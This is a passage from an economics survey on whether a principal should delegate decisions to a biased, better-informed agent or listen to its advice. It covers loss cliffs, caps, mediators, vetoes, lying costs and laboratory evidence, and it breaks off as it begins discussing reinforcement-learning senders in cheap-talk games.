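The constants come from a direct calculation, because those Dilmé prints for the agent's term differ between the proposition and its proof. If the two parties share the asymmetry, the extra term vanishes, and to a first approximation communication is as precise as with squared losses. If only the principal's loss is asymmetric and k = 1, her loss under communication rises from 0.33b to 0.48b, which still goes to zero as the bias does.

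The factor of four does more harm because it makes the principal shade her action down by w/6 on an interval of width w, which is the same fraction of every interval. With the smooth loss, she shades it down by about kw²/8, which becomes negligible compared with w when intervals are short. Dilmé's theorem assumes that the losses are three times differentiable, which excludes the four-to-one loss because its curvature jumps at zero. The theorem also requires some curvature at the ideal action, which excludes the power losses other than p = 2.

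### A cliff

In all the examples so far, the principal loses almost nothing by delegating to an agent with a small bias. This is no longer true if her loss jumps as soon as the action exceeds her ideal one.

Suppose the right share is also the most that the investor can tie up in the fund without missing a tax payment. Missing the payment costs a fixed penalty, K, on top of the squared error, however small the excess is. The firm does not pay the penalty and still wants x + b. If the investor delegates, the firm goes over the limit in every state, and her loss is

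K + b².

As b goes to zero, this approaches K. Even a firm that wants a hundredth of a percentage point too much makes her miss the payment every time.

Without any advice, she can choose a share a that is exceeded by the limit often enough. She goes over with probability a, so her expected loss is

1/12 + (a − 1/2)² + Ka.

The best choice is a = (1 − K)/2, for K up to 1, and it gives a loss of 1/12 + K/2 − K²/4. This is less than K when K² + 2K is more than 1/3, that is, when

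K > √(4/3) − 1, or about 0.155.

(If K is above 1, she invests nothing and loses 1/3, which is again less than K.) So when the penalty is above 0.155, roughly the loss from a 39-point error, ignoring the firm is better than full delegation at every positive bias, and there is no threshold below which delegation is better.

She can do even better by listening, although the cliff makes communication difficult too. If she learned that the limit lay in an interval narrower than √K, she would play safe by choosing the bottom of that interval. But a firm at that lower boundary would then strictly prefer the upper message, since it would raise the investment to the boundary without exceeding it. Every interval except the lowest must therefore be wider than √K, so the number of messages stays limited even as the bias shrinks to zero.

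With K = 0.2 and b = 0.01, the firm can say only whether the limit is below or above 23.3%, and the investor responds with 0% or 49%. A firm that sees a limit of exactly 23.3% would like 24.3%, which is equally far from the two responses. The investor misses the payment 25% of the time, and her loss is 0.105. Her loss would be 0.173 if she decided alone and 0.200 if she delegated.

When the bias is close to zero, communication has the lower loss once the cliff K exceeds about 0.024, which is well below 0.155. At K = 0.03, the loss is 0.027 under communication and 0.030 under delegation. At K = 0.01, it is 0.012 under communication and 0.010 under delegation, so the small-bias result still holds.

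The outcome also depends on whether the agent is biased towards the penalty or away from it. If the firm wants slightly less than the investor does, it never triggers the penalty, and the investor's loss from delegating is only b².

An upward-biased firm would also stop at the limit if it bore a small part of the penalty. Stopping at x gives the firm a loss of b², so any charge above b² for going over is enough. With b = 0.05 that is 0.0025, an eightieth of a penalty of 0.2. The firm would then take the investor's ideal action in every state, and the investor would lose nothing by delegating. Unlike a fixed cap on the share, the charge adjusts to the state, but someone has to be able to verify afterwards that the firm went over. This is the exception to the rule that the shape of the agent's loss doesn't matter under delegation, because the charge changes the agent's ideal action.

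### A steep slope instead of a cliff

Few penalties jump to full size at the limit. Suppose the penalty starts at zero and rises with the square of the excess until it reaches K at an excess of d, where it stays. An excess e smaller than d adds K(e/d)² to the loss. With K = 0.2 and d = 0.02, the full penalty applies from 2 points over the limit.

For biases below d, the loss under delegation is now

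(1 + K/d²) × b²,

which here is 501b². It goes to zero with the bias again, and so the small-bias result returns. The loss under communication hardly changes from its value with the sharp cliff, since most of the excesses that occur under communication are much larger than 2 points.

| Bias b | Delegation, sharp cliff | Communication, sharp cliff | Delegation, slope of 2 points | Communication, slope of 2 points |
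|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.103 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| 0.015 | 0.200 | 0.107 | 0.113 | 0.102 |
| 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.108 | 0.200 | 0.104 |
| 0.050 | 0.203 | 0.116 | 0.203 | 0.112 |

Delegation is better up to a bias of about 0.0143, or 0.7 of the width of the slope, compared with 0.289 in the uniform-quadratic case. A narrower slope reduces the threshold in proportion, so if the full penalty applies from 0.2 points over, the threshold is about 0.0014. A bias of 2% of the range would be harmless with squared losses, but here it makes the principal's loss under delegation almost twice her loss under communication. She therefore has to compare the bias with the distance over which her own losses become serious, as well as with her uncertainty about the state.

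Uncertainty about where the limit lies doesn't restore the result the way softening the cliff does. Suppose the cliff is sharp, K is 0.2, and the firm's estimate of the limit is off by up to 2 points either way, with every error equally likely. An unbiased firm, which minimizes expected squared error, invests exactly its estimate. It then exceeds the limit half the time, for an expected penalty of 0.1. The investor would prefer it to invest 2 points less than its estimate, which would avoid the penalty entirely and leave her with an expected loss of only about 0.0005.

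The two parties would agree completely if the firm knew the limit. Given what the firm does know, their ideal actions are 2 points apart because only one of them wants a safety margin. As in the model of Agastya and colleagues, this is the disagreement that matters. An agent can share the principal's goal in every state and still be a poor choice for full delegation if it does not share her fear of crossing the limit.

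## Limits on the agent and better ways of communicating

In all the cases above where communication did better than full delegation, the principal either handed over the whole decision or kept it. Many principals can also delegate within limits. The investor can sign a mandate that lets the firm choose freely among certain shares. If she picks those shares well, she never does worse than by asking for advice, whatever her loss function and the distribution of the state.

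### Offering what advice would have produced

Each equilibrium of the communication game has a set of actions that the principal takes in it. An agent who observes the state x can bring about any action in this set, but no other, by sending the message that leads to it. So the agent sends the message that leads to the action it likes best in the set.

Suppose that the principal gives the agent this list and lets it choose. In every state, the agent has the same options and preferences as before, so it chooses the same action (breaking any ties in the same way), and the principal's loss is the same. The best list she could offer is at least as good as this one, so the best limited delegation is never worse than communication. It is also never worse than full delegation, because she may put every action on the list.

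Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, credits Holmström with the underlying observation, which applies to any game the two parties might play. If the game can end in a random action, as when a go-between adds noise, the list must include lotteries over actions.

In the uniform-quadratic case with b = 0.05, the investor responds to the firm's advice by choosing a share of 6.7%, 30% or 73.3%, and her loss is 0.0159. She gets the same loss if she lets the firm choose among only those three shares. Permitting 17.2%, 50% and 82.8% instead reduces her loss to 0.0109. The firm then picks 17.2% whenever the right share is below 28.6%. If the firm had only told her that the right share was below 28.6%, she would choose the midpoint, 14.3%. Committing to the slightly higher 17.2% makes the low option attractive to the firm in more states, so the three options divide the range more evenly.

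### What the argument requires

The investor needs hardly any commitment to copy an equilibrium. When the firm picks 30% from the copied list, she learns that the right share is between 13% and 47%, and with that information she would choose 30% herself. She does need commitment to use the better list, because once the firm has picked 17.2% from it, she would like to reduce the share to 14.3%.

She also needs limits that someone can enforce. Her bank can refuse to transfer more than a certain share of her savings, but a hospital may be unable to specify in advance which treatments a surgeon can choose. Liang (2013) points out in *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary* that Dessein assumes the parties can't write a contract on actions, so the principal must delegate fully or not at all. Dessein's comparison is the relevant one for principals who can't write such contracts.

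Finally, the agent must have the same information under both arrangements. When a firm knows only which of ten cells the state is in, its advice leaves the investor with a loss of 0.0008, and no list offered to a fully informed firm gives a loss that low. In Deimen and Szalay's 2018 model, where the agent chooses what to learn, copying fails because good advice may lead the principal to take any action. The copied list then contains every action, which is full delegation, and the agent would go back to learning what serves its own interests.

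When these conditions hold, limited delegation does at least as well as communication in every case where full delegation did worse. The table gives the principal's loss in five of these cases, with one set of permitted actions for each.

| Case | Communication | Full delegation | Limited delegation | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, b = 0.03 | 0.00083 | 0.00090 | 0.00054 | Up to 7%, or 93% to 97% |
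| Two clusters, b = 0.10 | 0.00083 | 0.0100 | 0.00083 | 5% or 95% |
| Three states, b = 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0%, 50% or 100% |
| Beta distribution with p = 2, b = 0.23 | 0.0494 | 0.0529 | 0.0326 | Up to 64% |
| Disagreement that grows with a uniform state, a = 0.77 | 0.0422 | 0.0529 | 0.0207 | Changes of up to 1.08 standard deviations |

The last row uses the model of Deimen and Szalay, who compare communication only with unconstrained delegation. In that model, a principal who can forbid the largest changes to the plan loses half as much as she would under communication. The argument also applies to the cliff example, where permitting only 0% and 49% gives the investor the same 0.105 as listening.

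### The best cap in the standard example

A firm that always wants to invest too much is most harmful when the right share is already high, because the investor knows that the share can't exceed 100%. So it makes sense for her to set a cap, c. The firm chooses x + b until this reaches c, and chooses c in all higher states. Her loss is

(c − b)b² + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The first term comes from the states in which the firm is free, and the other two from the states in which the cap binds. The loss is smallest when b² = (1 − c)², which gives

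c = 1 − b, with a loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.05, the cap is 95%, and it binds when the right share is above 90%. The average right share in those states is 95%, so the investor would choose the same cap if she knew only that it was binding. The cap reduces her loss only slightly, from 0.0025 to 0.0023, because it rarely binds. At b = 0.2, it reduces her loss from 0.040 to 0.029. Full delegation is better than deciding alone only until b reaches 0.289, but delegation with the best cap remains better until b reaches 1/2, where the cap is 50% and always binds.

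She would not gain by also forbidding some shares below the cap. Suppose she rules out everything between 40% and 50%. A firm that wants 44% now takes 40%, and one that wants 46% takes 50%. Over the affected states her average error is still b, but the error now varies by up to 5 points in either direction, so she loses more. Mylovanov shows that for a uniform state this reasoning applies to any symmetric loss under which each further unit of error adds more loss than the last, if the possible actions run from b to 1. The best cap is 1 − b for all such losses.

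Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that in the uniform-quadratic case the cap also beats every rule that uses randomness. A principal could offer the firm a lower average share in low states and deter it from exaggerating by attaching more randomness to higher reports. But she would then have to add that randomness in all higher states, and she would lose more than she gained.

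### When a single cap is still best

With other distributions, a gap can pay. The firm moves down to the bottom of the gap in the lower half of the affected states and up to the top in the upper half. If lower states are likelier, it moves down more often than up, and the average error falls below b. For a short gap of length g, the change in the principal's loss is approximately

(g³/12) × (f(x) + b f′(x)),

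where f is the density of the state and f′ its slope. A gap therefore hurts her unless the density falls, in proportion to its height, at a rate of more than 1/b. This is a demanding condition when the bias is small. With b = 0.05, the density would have to fall by almost two thirds over 5 percentage points.

With a constant bias and quadratic losses, a single cap is optimal if the density is log-concave, because the cap then already binds wherever the density falls that fast. The Beta distribution in the table is an example. The two-cluster density is not log-concave, since it drops to zero at 10%. For that density and b = 0.1, the best single cap is 95%, with a loss of 0.0054, more than six times the loss from permitting only 5% and 95%.

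Other economists have derived such conditions for wider classes of preferences. As Mylovanov summarizes them, Martimort and Semenov found a condition on the principal's beliefs under which the best set has no gaps when both parties have quadratic losses. Alonso and Matouschek allowed the bias to vary with the state and required only the principal's payoff to be quadratic. Amador and Bagwell, who applied their results to trade agreements, also considered payoffs that are not quadratic. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* derives the same conditions as these last two pairs under weaker technical assumptions, and applies them to a regulator who controls a monopolist's price without knowing its costs. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator should set a price cap and let the firm choose any price up to it.

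A cap of 1 − b gives more freedom to an agent with a smaller bias. Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, note that this relationship holds if the principal restricts herself to intervals but can fail if she may use any set. The relationship also depends on why she delegates. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who offers a menu to someone who may reject everything on it. Intervals are again optimal with quadratic losses and a log-concave distribution, but the proposer offers less choice when the other party is likely to agree, because there is less risk of rejection.

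### A principal who does not know the distribution

The investor can find the best cap only if she knows how likely the different states are. She also needs to know this to interpret vague advice. Full delegation doesn't require this knowledge, because with a constant bias her loss is b² under every distribution of states.

A principal who wants the best possible guarantee can compare arrangements by their loss under the least favorable distribution. If the investor always puts in 50%, that loss is 0.25, since the right share may always be 0% or 100%. Under full delegation it is b². A cap can't improve the guarantee, because the right share may always be too low for the cap to bind.

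McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, find the arrangement with the best guarantee when the principal may also use lotteries. Both parties have quadratic losses, and the bias may rise or fall with the state. The agent reports the state, and the principal has committed to a lottery over actions for each report. Higher reports carry at least as much randomness, which the agent dislikes, so it accepts an average action below its ideal instead of exaggerating. When the agent is biased upwards, the solution has up to three regions:

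- **Accommodation.** In low states, if the disagreement there is small enough, the agent gets its ideal action.
- **Calibrated randomization.** In intermediate states, each report leads to a different lottery, with an average between the two parties' ideal actions.
- **Pooling.** In the highest states, every report leads to the same lottery.

Suppose the firm wants a share of 1.3x when the investor's ideal share is x. McGovern and colleagues' formulas then give the firm its ideal share as long as x is below 0.55. Between 0.55 and 0.77, each report leads to its own lottery. Above 0.77, the firm's average share is always 88%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The investor loses at most 0.027 in any state, compared with at most 0.09 under full delegation and 0.035 under a simple cap of 81%. The cap therefore provides most of the benefit in this case.

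With a constant bias there is no accommodation region, and the guaranteed loss is

b² × (1 − ½e^(−(1 − b)/b))².

At b = 0.2 this is 0.0393, compared with 0.0400 under full delegation. If the right share is 40%, the firm gets 58.6% on average instead of 60%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. At b = 0.05 the improvement is about one part in a hundred million. A principal who knows only that the bias is small and constant can therefore delegate fully and get almost the best available guarantee. By the copying argument, no form of advice could improve on that best guarantee.

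The least favorable distribution is roughly exponential with mean b, cut off at 1. Its density falls at rate 1/b, so leaving gaps in the agent's permitted actions doesn't change the principal's expected payoff. The average of all states above any given state is b higher than that state, so the principal can't gain from capping the agent's action either.

The guarantee is a cautious standard. For example, an investor who knows that the state falls into two clusters can do much better by using that knowledge.

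McGovern and colleagues compare their result with others that assume different kinds of ignorance. Jia (2026) also studies quadratic losses and a constant bias, but assumes the principal knows the average state, and also finds a randomized rule. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) consider several decisions at once and a principal who knows the agent's preferred actions in each state but not how much the agent dislikes the alternatives. The best guarantee in their setting comes from a convex set of permitted actions (one without gaps), even if the principal also doesn't know the distribution of states. Carrasco and Moreira (2013) find that full delegation is optimal when the range of possible states is unbounded. The formula for a constant bias is consistent with this, because the gain from randomizing vanishes as the range grows relative to the bias.

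### Mediators and noise

It may seem unfair to let the principal choose the best form of delegation and compare it with a single message. Goltsman and colleagues work out how much better communication can get in the uniform-quadratic case. They let the two parties use a mediator, a neutral third party who hears the agent's report and recommends an action that the principal is free to ignore. The lowest loss she can achieve, for any bias up to 1/2, is

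b(1 − b)/3.

A mediator helps by adding noise to the agent's report. Just passing the report on, or leaving out some of the detail, would not help, because the agent could do that itself. Suppose b = 0.2. Without a mediator, the firm can say only whether the right share is below or above 10%, and the investor responds with 5% or 55%. With a mediator, the firm reports a share, and the mediator recommends 20% if that share is below 20%. If it is higher, the mediator recommends 60% with probability 15/16 and 20% with probability 1/16.

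An investor who hears "20%" can't tell whether the right share is low or the mediator has concealed a high report. The right share averages 20% across the two cases, so she follows the recommendation. Without the noise, she would infer that the share was below 20% and invest only 10%. The noise makes the low recommendation more acceptable to a firm with an upward bias, so the firm is willing to report honestly in more states. When the right share is at the boundary of 20%, the firm would like 40%, which is equally far from 20% and 60%. The investor's loss falls from 0.0608 to 0.0533.

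The noise can also come from the communication channel itself. In a scheme proposed by Blume, Board and Kawamura, the channel sometimes replaces the agent's message with a random one. Goltsman and colleagues show that this scheme is optimal. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of conversation do equally well. In Krishna and Morgan's version, the agent first says whether the state is high or low while both parties exchange random messages, which work like a coin toss that neither controls. If the state is high, the toss determines whether the agent gives more detail. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can do as well as the mediator.

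All these methods reduce the agent's loss in the lowest state, state 0. In the uniform-quadratic case, the principal's loss under any form of communication equals b(1 − b)/3 plus a third of the agent's loss in that state. With b = 0.05 and a single message, the agent in state 0 wants 5% and gets 6.7%. Because these are already close, perfect mediation lowers the principal's loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158.

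| Bias b | Single message | Best mediated communication | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0657 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Full delegation has a lower loss than mediated communication when b² < b(1 − b)/3, which means b < 1/4. The best possible communication therefore lowers the threshold for full delegation from 0.289 to 0.25, and the small-bias result still holds. The loss under the best cap is lower than under mediated communication by b(1 − 2b)²/3, which is positive for every bias below 1/2.

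### Delegating to someone in between

A principal who can't enforce limits may still be able to choose who decides. Dessein shows that her best choice is sometimes to give control to an intermediary who knows less than the agent but whose interests are closer to hers. The intermediary asks the agent for advice and then decides. The agent tells the intermediary more than it would tell the principal, because the agent and the intermediary disagree less, and the intermediary's decision is less biased than the agent's would be.

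Suppose b = 0.25, a bias at which the firm can tell the investor nothing useful in a single message. The investor appoints a manager whose bias is 0.125. The firm can tell this manager whether the right share is below or above 25%, and the manager invests 25% or 75%. The investor's loss is 0.052, compared with 0.0625 if the firm decides and 0.083 if she decides alone. In the uniform-quadratic case, a well-chosen intermediary does better than both alternatives when b is between 1/6 and about 0.354. When b is below 1/6, the loss of information outweighs the improvement in control, and she should delegate directly to the firm. A cap is better than an intermediary if she can enforce one, with a loss of 0.042 at b = 0.25.

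The manager must be unable to delegate the decision to the agent. Liang observes that Dessein's result implies that a manager who is free to delegate would prefer this to asking the agent for advice. The investor would then get the agent's decision after all.

Liang studies delegation through an intermediary, who receives a set of permitted actions and can remove some before passing it on. If the intermediary's bias lies between the principal's and the agent's, the principal loses nothing, because the intermediary would prefer a looser cap and so passes on the principal's cap of 1 − b unchanged. An intermediary with a bias opposite to the agent's tightens the cap. With b = 0.05 and a compliance officer whose bias is −0.05, the cap falls from 95% to 85%, and the investor's loss rises from 0.0023 to 0.0032, which is worse than under full delegation. The investor can reduce this loss by removing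 some moderately high shares from the set and leaving a single higher one. The officer must then choose between permitting that share and leaving the firm with an option that is much too low.

In such a hierarchy, the principal can't give her list directly to the agent, so the copying argument no longer applies. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, Liang finds that for some combinations of biases, a minister does better by listening to a junior expert through a senior official than by delegating through that official.

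### Keeping a veto

Another way to limit an agent is to let it propose an action and keep the right to reject it. Dessein finds that a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In the uniform case, according to Mylovanov's restatement, full delegation is better than a veto as long as

b ≤ (1 − p)/3,

where p is the default, the action that follows a rejection.

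Suppose b = 0.05 and the investor's savings go into the fund at a default share of 50% if she rejects the firm's proposal. The threshold is then 1/6, and b is below it, so she should give up the veto. If the firm knows the right share is 56%, it would like to propose 61%, but in equilibrium she would take any proposal between 50% and 70% as a sign that the right share is close to 50%, and reject it. The firm therefore proposes 70%. She accepts because the right share averages 60% when the firm proposes 70%, and 70% is no further from 60% than 50% is. Her error is 14 percentage points, instead of 5 without the veto. The veto helps when the right share is near 50%, but overall it raises her loss from 0.0025 to 0.0032.

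Mylovanov shows that the result changes if the principal can choose the default. If the investor sets it at 1 − b, which is 95% in this example, the firm proposes 45% when the right share is 40%. She can infer that 40% would be better, but her only alternative to 45% is 95%, so she accepts. She rejects any proposal above 95%, so the firm never makes one. The outcome is the same as with the best cap, although she keeps the right to reject any proposal. A moderate default would give her a reason to use that right. If the default were 50%, she would infer from a proposal of 52% that the right share was 47%, and she would reject the proposal because 50% is closer.

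So in this example she needs to commit both to the default and to having no other way to overrule the firm. The smaller the bias, the more extreme the default has to be. More generally, a veto with a suitable default can reproduce the outcome of any set of permitted actions, unless the agent wants more than the principal in some low state and less in some higher one, as the firm that prefers balanced portfolios does. Even with the right default, the game may have other, worse equilibria, which is a reason to prefer an enforceable cap where one is available.

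The value of a veto also depends on what the agent might propose. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, presents a model in which a veto beats delegation whatever the agent's bias, if the veto deters the agent from proposing low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, find that a veto is optimal when the agent wants the same thing in every state and the principal is more averse than the agent to the risk of leaving the status quo.

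## Whether advisers distort as much as the theory predicts

The argument so far assumes that the agent will send any message that moves the decision its way. That assumption makes its advice vague, and the vagueness is the reason to delegate. Suppose instead that the firm is biased but never misstates a fact. When 40% is right it says 40%, although it would like the investor to choose 45%. She invests 40% and loses nothing. If she signs the mandate, the firm invests 45%, because its honesty doesn't constrain how it invests, and she loses b². With a truthful adviser, delegation is therefore worse than communication at every positive bias. Kartik (2008) points out in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that Dessein had already noted this extreme case.

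### A cost of lying

Kartik's model covers the ground between the truthful adviser and the unscrupulous one. The agent reports a number, m, and bears a cost if m differs from the state. In the uniform-quadratic case the agent's total loss is

(a − x − b)² + k(m − x)²,

where a is the principal's action and k measures how much the agent minds lying. With k = 0 the model is the usual one. With k = 1/4, a lie of 10 percentage points costs the agent as much as an action 5 points away from its ideal. The cost may come from audits, from the work of falsifying figures, or from a dislike of lying.

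The agent still exaggerates. By claiming slightly more, it moves the action closer to its ideal, which is b higher, and pays for a slightly bigger lie. Except near the bottom of the range, where exaggeration starts from zero, the two effects balance when

b = k(m − x), which gives m − x = b/k.

With b = 0.05 and k = 1/4, the firm exaggerates by almost 20 points in most states. When the right investment is 40%, it says 59%. The investor knows the firm's rule, so she infers the right figure and invests 40%. The firm gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because if it said 40%, she would infer that the right figure was 23%.

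Reports stop revealing the exact right share near the top, where the firm has no higher numbers left to claim. For every right share above 80%, it says 100%, and the investor responds with 90%. Her whole loss comes from those states. Some pooling of this kind remains however large k is, because the range has an upper limit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani found in an earlier paper that if the state has no upper limit, a fully revealing equilibrium exists at any positive k.

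The table applies Kartik's equilibrium conditions to a bias of 0.05. Under delegation the loss is 0.0025 in every row.

| Cost of lying, k | States that the agent reveals exactly | Loss under communication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | Below 55% | 0.0031 |
| 0.25 | Below 80% | 0.0007 |
| 1 | Below 93% | 0.00003 |

At k = 1/4, the small-bias result reverses. The pool at the top is about 4b wide, so the loss under communication is about (4b)³/12, or 16b³/3. This loss shrinks with the cube of the bias, while the loss under delegation shrinks only with the square, so communication is better when b is below 3/16. Kartik proves that this also holds for every higher k, and numerical analysis in the same paper extends the result to all biases. When the bias is above 1/4, cheap talk conveys no information, but the reports here still carry some until b reaches k + 1/4.

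For costs below 1/4, the same conditions give a loss of about b³/(3k²) when the bias is small. This is less than the loss from delegation, b², once b is below roughly 3k². At k = 0.1, delegation is better with a bias of 0.05, but communication is better with a bias of 0.01, where its loss is 0.00003 against 0.0001. Any positive cost of lying therefore reverses Dessein's ranking for the smallest biases, where his result seemed safest. The reversal matters less when k is smaller. At k = 0.01 it happens only when the bias is below about 0.0003, which an investor could reasonably ignore.

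The agent has less reason to welcome this and would still prefer delegation. At k = 1 and b = 0.05, its loss is about 0.005, half of which is the penalty for exaggerations that mislead nobody.

Credulous principals can have a similar effect. Kartik shows that if the agent thinks the principal will take its report literally with probability q, this works like a lying cost of k = q/(1 − q), so a one-in-five chance corresponds to k = 1/4. However, the report that minimizes this cost is x + b rather than the truth.

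A principal who always believes the firm's report has in effect delegated the decision. The firm reports 45%, she invests 45%, and her loss is b². In the standard example she does much better than a sophisticated principal does with cheap talk, because her credulity commits her not to discount the report. Her credulity helps her only if the firm knows about it. If the firm instead expects her to subtract 20 points, it will add 20, and she will invest far too much.

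### What advisers do in the laboratory

People often pass up gains from lying. Zhang and Bayer (2022), in *Delegation Based on Cheap Talk*, cite a meta-analysis of 90 studies in which subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Many such studies have no strategic listener, though, so the relevant experiments here are those using a version of Crawford and Sobel's game.

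The best-known experiment is by Cai and Wang (2006). The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender could pick any set of states, and the receiver saw one number drawn at random from that set. With states two units apart and losses that depend only on distance, a strategic sender could be fully honest at a bias of up to 1 and could convey nothing at a bias above 2.5. Cai and Wang were mainly interested in biases so large that every equilibrium is uninformative.

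As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when the bias was larger. But they consistently revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows (economists call this overcommunication), and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have in that equilibrium. Yet both sides earned on average very nearly what that equilibrium predicts, according to the abstract of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. The receivers had better information but used it badly, because they discounted the messages too little. Earnings are what matter to a principal choosing between advice and delegation, and the theory predicted them well.

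In *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz that let sellers make unverifiable claims about the quality of an asset. Trade increased, but mainly because gullible buyers bid too much, often more than the asset was worth.

Cai and Wang attribute overcommunication to limited reasoning. In their model, a sender at the lowest level tells the truth and a receiver at that level believes it. A sender one level up exaggerates just enough to exploit a believer, a receiver at that level corrects for the exaggeration, and so on. Because each exaggeration starts from the truth, the reports still convey some information. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types, but only a few of them were at the honest lowest level, so most of the extra information did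 not come from reluctance to lie.

In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) later repeated, with Taiwanese subjects, a five-state experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer and found similar overcommunication. They also ran a simpler version with three states and found behavior closer to equilibrium. This also suggests that overcommunication comes from confusion rather than a dislike of lying, since making the game easier to understand should reduce only the confusion.

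It is less clear whether overcommunication lasts. One experiment from the survey, by Blume and three co-authors, ran for forty rounds, and in the last five, senders were still revealing information that no equilibrium would reveal. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private biases sent messages to one receiver. They also overcommunicated, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down. Competition and uncertainty about the biases may explain the difference, so the result does not show that communication with a single adviser whose bias is known would also break down.

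### Exaggeration that the principal can undo

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of experiments in two findings. Less information gets through as preferences diverge, but the experiments give little or no support for the partitions the theory predicts. Instead, senders seem to simply add some amount to the true state.

The investor therefore needs to know how much the firm's exaggeration varies from case to case. If the firm always added 10 points, she could subtract 10 and lose nothing. If the amount varies and she subtracts the average, her loss is the variance of the amount. (This ignores the top of the range, where the firm can't add the full amount.) Suppose b = 0.05 and the firm adds between 0 and 10 points, with equal probability. Her loss is 0.1²/12, or 0.0008, a third of the 0.0025 she would lose by delegating. If the firm adds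 between 0 and 20 points, her loss is 0.0033 and she should delegate.

With such an adviser, communication is better than delegation whenever the standard deviation of the exaggeration is smaller than the bias. The average exaggeration doesn't matter if the decision-maker knows it, because she can subtract it. But Cai and Wang's receivers apparently did not correct for it enough, and an adviser who learned that the decision-maker was subtracting a fixed amount would have a reason to exaggerate more.

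### Whether principals delegate

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) let principals either delegate fully to an informed agent or keep the decision and hear a cheap-talk message. In the first of two games, delegating was worse for the principal than deciding with honest advice or with no advice. Principals almost always kept the decision, and their agents told the truth.

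In the second game, the only communication equilibrium was uninformative and delegation was better. Significantly more principals delegated than asked for advice, as the theory recommends. But a non-negligible fraction kept the decision, and some agents gave them useful information although the equilibrium predicted none. Lai and Lim attribute this "under-delegation" to a belief that the agent would not be fully strategic. The belief matched how agents behaved, so it was not simply a mistake.

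Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a larger test, with 466 subjects, of the game described earlier, where a manager and a worker agree in three states and are opposed in a fourth. They varied the probability of agreement, and managers who delegated could also rule out some of the three projects. The table shows how many more points per round managers earned than they would have by always choosing project A, the best choice without information, in the stages where the experimenters imposed delegation or communication. The last column comes from a later stage, where managers chose between the two.

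| Probability of agreement | Gain from advice | Gain from delegating, with limits | Managers who chose advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23.0 | 21.2 | 63% |
| 60% | 9.6 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 40% | −3.5 | −9.5 | 71% |

The first row comes closest to testing Dessein's claim. The predicted gain there is 22.5 from full delegation and 17.5 from advice in the best equilibrium where nobody randomizes. Only 37% of managers delegated. The others lost nothing by refusing, since advice earned at least as much as delegation, and the small difference was not statistically significant. This is partly consistent with the theory, because the game also has an equilibrium with randomization in which advice brings 24.1.

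At the 60% level, advice was clearly better than delegation. At the 40% level, managers would have done best to ignore the worker, and they lost points under both arrangements because they believed too much of the advice or permitted the worker too much. When the experimenters removed the option of limiting the worker, only 15% of managers delegated at the 60% level and 6% at the 40% level. The rest were right not to, because at both levels full delegation should earn less than always choosing A.

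The workers were honest mainly when it suited them. They reported truthfully in at least 92% of cases when interests agreed, but admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2% to 12% of cases when interests conflicted. Advice did well mainly because the two sides often wanted the same thing, and because the other messages stay mostly reliable when a worker lies only in the fourth state. We can infer little from this about an adviser with the same small bias in every state, who always has something to gain by exaggerating.

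A separate task measured the workers' dislike of lying. Each saw a number from 1 to 6 and earned more by reporting a higher one. About a third always told the truth and 39% always reported 6. But honesty in this task barely predicted honesty in the main game (the correlation was 0.10 and not significant). The aversion to lying that k represents in Kartik's model may therefore depend on the situation as much as on the person, and a principal can't safely rely on a measurement of it from a different setting.

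With a 60% probability of agreement, workers told the truth in 15.7% of conflicts when they could only make factual statements and in 2.5% when they could only recommend a project. Asking for facts seems to make lying a little harder, but most workers still lied.

Principals may also keep control for its own sake. *The Lure of Authority* (2012), by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, found that people often kept authority when giving it up would have earned them more. Their game involves effort rather than cheap talk, so it can't show how principals judge advice. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, questionnaire answers about control and power did not predict who delegated, but managers who had earned relatively more from delegation in the earlier rounds were more likely to choose it.

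### Learning algorithms, errors and flattery

An algorithm that learns from rewards has no aversion to lying unless its designer builds a penalty for lying into the reward. *The Algorithmic Advantage: How Reinforcement Learning Generates Rich Communication* (2026) replaces the rational sender in a cheap-talk game with a Q-learning algorithm. The algorithm estimates the reward from each message in each state and updates its estimates after every round. It mostly uses a "softmax" rule, which sends messages with higher estimated rewards more often but keeps trying the others.

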